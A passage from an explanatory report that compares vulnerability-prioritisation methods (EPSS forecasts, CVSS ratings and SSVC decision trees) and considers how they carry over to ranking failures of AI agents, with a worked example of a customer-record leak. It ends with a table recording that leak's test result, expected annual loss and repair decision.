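Picking flaws at random would have given 2.8% in the last column, so the severity rule did only about 1.4 times as well as chance. It also selected far more flaws than most organisations can fix. FIRST cites research that organisations fix an average of 10% to 15% of their open flaws each month. But the two rules being compared select very different numbers of flaws, the 10% cutoff is arbitrary by FIRST's own account, and FIRST is assessing its own product.

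Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two scores more fairly by selecting the same share of flaws with each. They took each flaw's scores 30 days after it was published, selected the top 5% by each score, and counted how many of those flaws entered a US government catalogue of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

| | Flaws published March to December 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
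|---|---|---|
| Later entered the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by CVSS under other ways of breaking ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

EPSS clearly did better in 2025. The 2026 result is too close to call, partly because it rests on only 11 flaws and partly because of ties. In 2025, the CVSS list had room for 1,919 flaws, but 3,743 tied at a score of 9.8, so an arbitrary rule, earliest publication first, filled 1,678 of the places. These ties are an example of range compression, which does the most damage at the cutoff between flaws that get attention and flaws that don't.

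Both methods missed more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue. EPSS caught a smaller share than it did in FIRST's test, probably because FIRST included older flaws that attackers were already using, while Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded flaws already in the catalogue. The study used version 4 of EPSS. Empirical Security, which builds the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 raised the model's ranking score from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025.

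Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They looked up the EPSS histories of 1,226 flaws in the government catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached a score of 50% before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score by then. The missing scores are a real weakness, because a forecast can't help with a flaw that attackers exploit before it has a score.

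But the 50% threshold is too harsh a test. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, note that a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation ranked above 88% of all flaws in 2022. If the forecast is accurate, about nine in ten such flaws should go unexploited over the next month. A team with a limited budget needs exploited flaws to rank near the top, which is possible even when their scores are well below 50%.

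Koscinski and colleagues found that 12 of 13 exploited Microsoft flaws had high CVSS scores. But more than half of the 600 flaws they studied fell in the top three CVSS score bands, so a high score did little to narrow down which flaws to fix first.

The evidence therefore favours forecasts for estimating likelihood, but a forecast doesn't measure risk. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* states that EPSS should never be treated as a risk score, since it ignores the value of the system and the damage an attack would do. A forecast's advantage over a rating is that a probability can be used in further calculations, such as the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of an organisation's flaws.

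### What carries over to AI

The EPSS numbers themselves don't transfer to failures like A, B and C. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that EPSS rates published flaws that have an entry in a public list, and is trained on exploitation attempts recorded by sensors at many organisations. A company's false refund promises are not in that list and happen without an attacker. A leak from its agent depends on that company's own prompts and permissions, so records from other companies would be only loosely relevant. Kaur could not find a large public collection of real attacks on language models.

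EPSS also counts attempts whether or not they succeed. This matters less for an ordinary flaw, because a reliable exploit will usually work on an unpatched system. For failure B, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so a forecast of attempts would have to be combined with a success curve.

Rare, targeted attacks are a further difficulty. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network attacked in 2015 and found that they disagreed strongly. EPSS scores were very low for equipment such as substation devices. Hellsten and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making money from attacking such equipment, which wouldn't matter to an attacker with political aims. Disagreement alone doesn't show which score is right, but a model that learns mostly from common attacks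 may underrate an unusual attacker, and the same would apply to a forecast for AI.

The method applies to AI failures better than the numbers do. A company can log suspicious attempts against its agent, forecast next month's total, and compare the forecast with the actual count. It can also adapt Martinuz and Ceravolo's test to its own scoring scheme. It would record each failure's score 30 days after discovery, select as many of the highest-scoring failures as it could fix, and later calculate how much of the actual loss those failures caused.

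### A decision tree instead of a product

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids multiplication. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, argue that "decisions are not numbers" and that a method for choosing actions should produce actions. They calculate that a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 is really 60% "high" and 40% "critical", because the score is meant to be accurate only to within half a point.

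The version for organisations that install patches, described in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, asks four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or active use by attackers?
- **Exposure:** is the system hard to reach, partly restricted, or open to the internet?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- **Human impact:** is the effect on safety and the organisation's mission low, medium, high or very high?

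A table assigns one of four actions to each of the 72 possible combinations of answers. Seven combinations lead to "defer", 42 to "scheduled" (the next regular maintenance), 20 to "out-of-cycle" (sooner than usual) and three to "immediate". All three immediate cases involve active exploitation of a system open to the internet.

The categories have no numbers attached, so the outcome can't depend on how they are numbered. Anyone who objects to a decision can point to the row that produced it. CERT/CC accepts that teams with different appetites for risk may assign different actions to the same row, provided each team documents its choice and applies it consistently.

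SSVC can still give the same priority to attacks with very different chances of success. The agent is open to the internet, attackers can automate their attempts, and an attacker is already trying, so if a leak has medium impact, B and C are both "out-of-cycle". None of the four questions covers how often an attack succeeds. The company could add one, such as whether an attacker making 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success, a 1% to 10% chance, or more. That would separate C, at 0.2%, from B, at 63%.

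Spring and colleagues avoid numerical inputs because they think vulnerability management lacks both the data and an agreed way to measure it. That argument is weaker for AI failures whose rates testers can measure. Spring and colleagues also describe their decision trees as hypotheses that need testing. In Koscinski and colleagues' study, which used a US government version of SSVC, the result depended heavily on one answer, the level of impact on the organisation and the public. With medium impact, the top three groups held 8, 13 and 37 of the 600 flaws, but with low or high impact they together held more than half.

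### When a coarse score is enough

A coarse score is good enough when a better one would lead to the same action. This is clearest when the estimated losses are far apart. If each of two estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, their order can't reverse when they differ by more than a factor of 100. If instead the factor of ten is a 95% range and the errors are independent, a 26-fold gap gives 97.5% confidence in the order. Rough estimates are therefore enough to rank A and C, which differ by a factor of 100, but not A and B, which differ by a factor of three.

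A rough sort is also enough for urgent triage. When forty reports arrive on the day of a new release, stopping to estimate losses delays reading them. For that day, the team can choose which to read first by whether attackers are already using the failure and whether the harm can be reversed. The team should replace this rough sort before committing a large budget.

Even a coarse score must be based on the right quantities. Otherwise it can rank two failures in the wrong order despite a hundredfold gap between them, as the risk team's matrix did with A and C. Coarse scores also work badly near the budget cutoff, where many items tie and the tie-breaking rule determines which ones get fixed.

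With any score, a team should record enough information for someone else to redo the decision. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) recommends storing an EPSS score with its date, its percentile and the version of the model that produced it, because an undated score can mislead. Teams should record at least as much context with AI failure rates.

| Item | Example for failure B |
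|---|---|
| Failure and judge | The agent releases another customer's records; staff checked every flagged reply |
| Test result | 2 leaks in 2,000 attempts, with 100 attempts on each of 20 targets |
| System tested | Model and prompt versions of 3 November 2026, default temperature |
| Exposure | One attacker making 1,000 attempts a year at one target; a guess from account logs |
| Cost | $500,000 for the first leak, nothing for later ones; finance team's estimate |
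| Expected annual loss | $316,000; from $57,000 to $487,000 given the test result |
| Repair | Halving the rate costs $100,000 and saves about $119,000 in the first year |
| What would change the decision | Fewer than 650 or more than 2,570 attempts a year, or a cheaper way to limit attempts |
| Next review | Any change of model, prompt or permissions, and no later than May 2027 |
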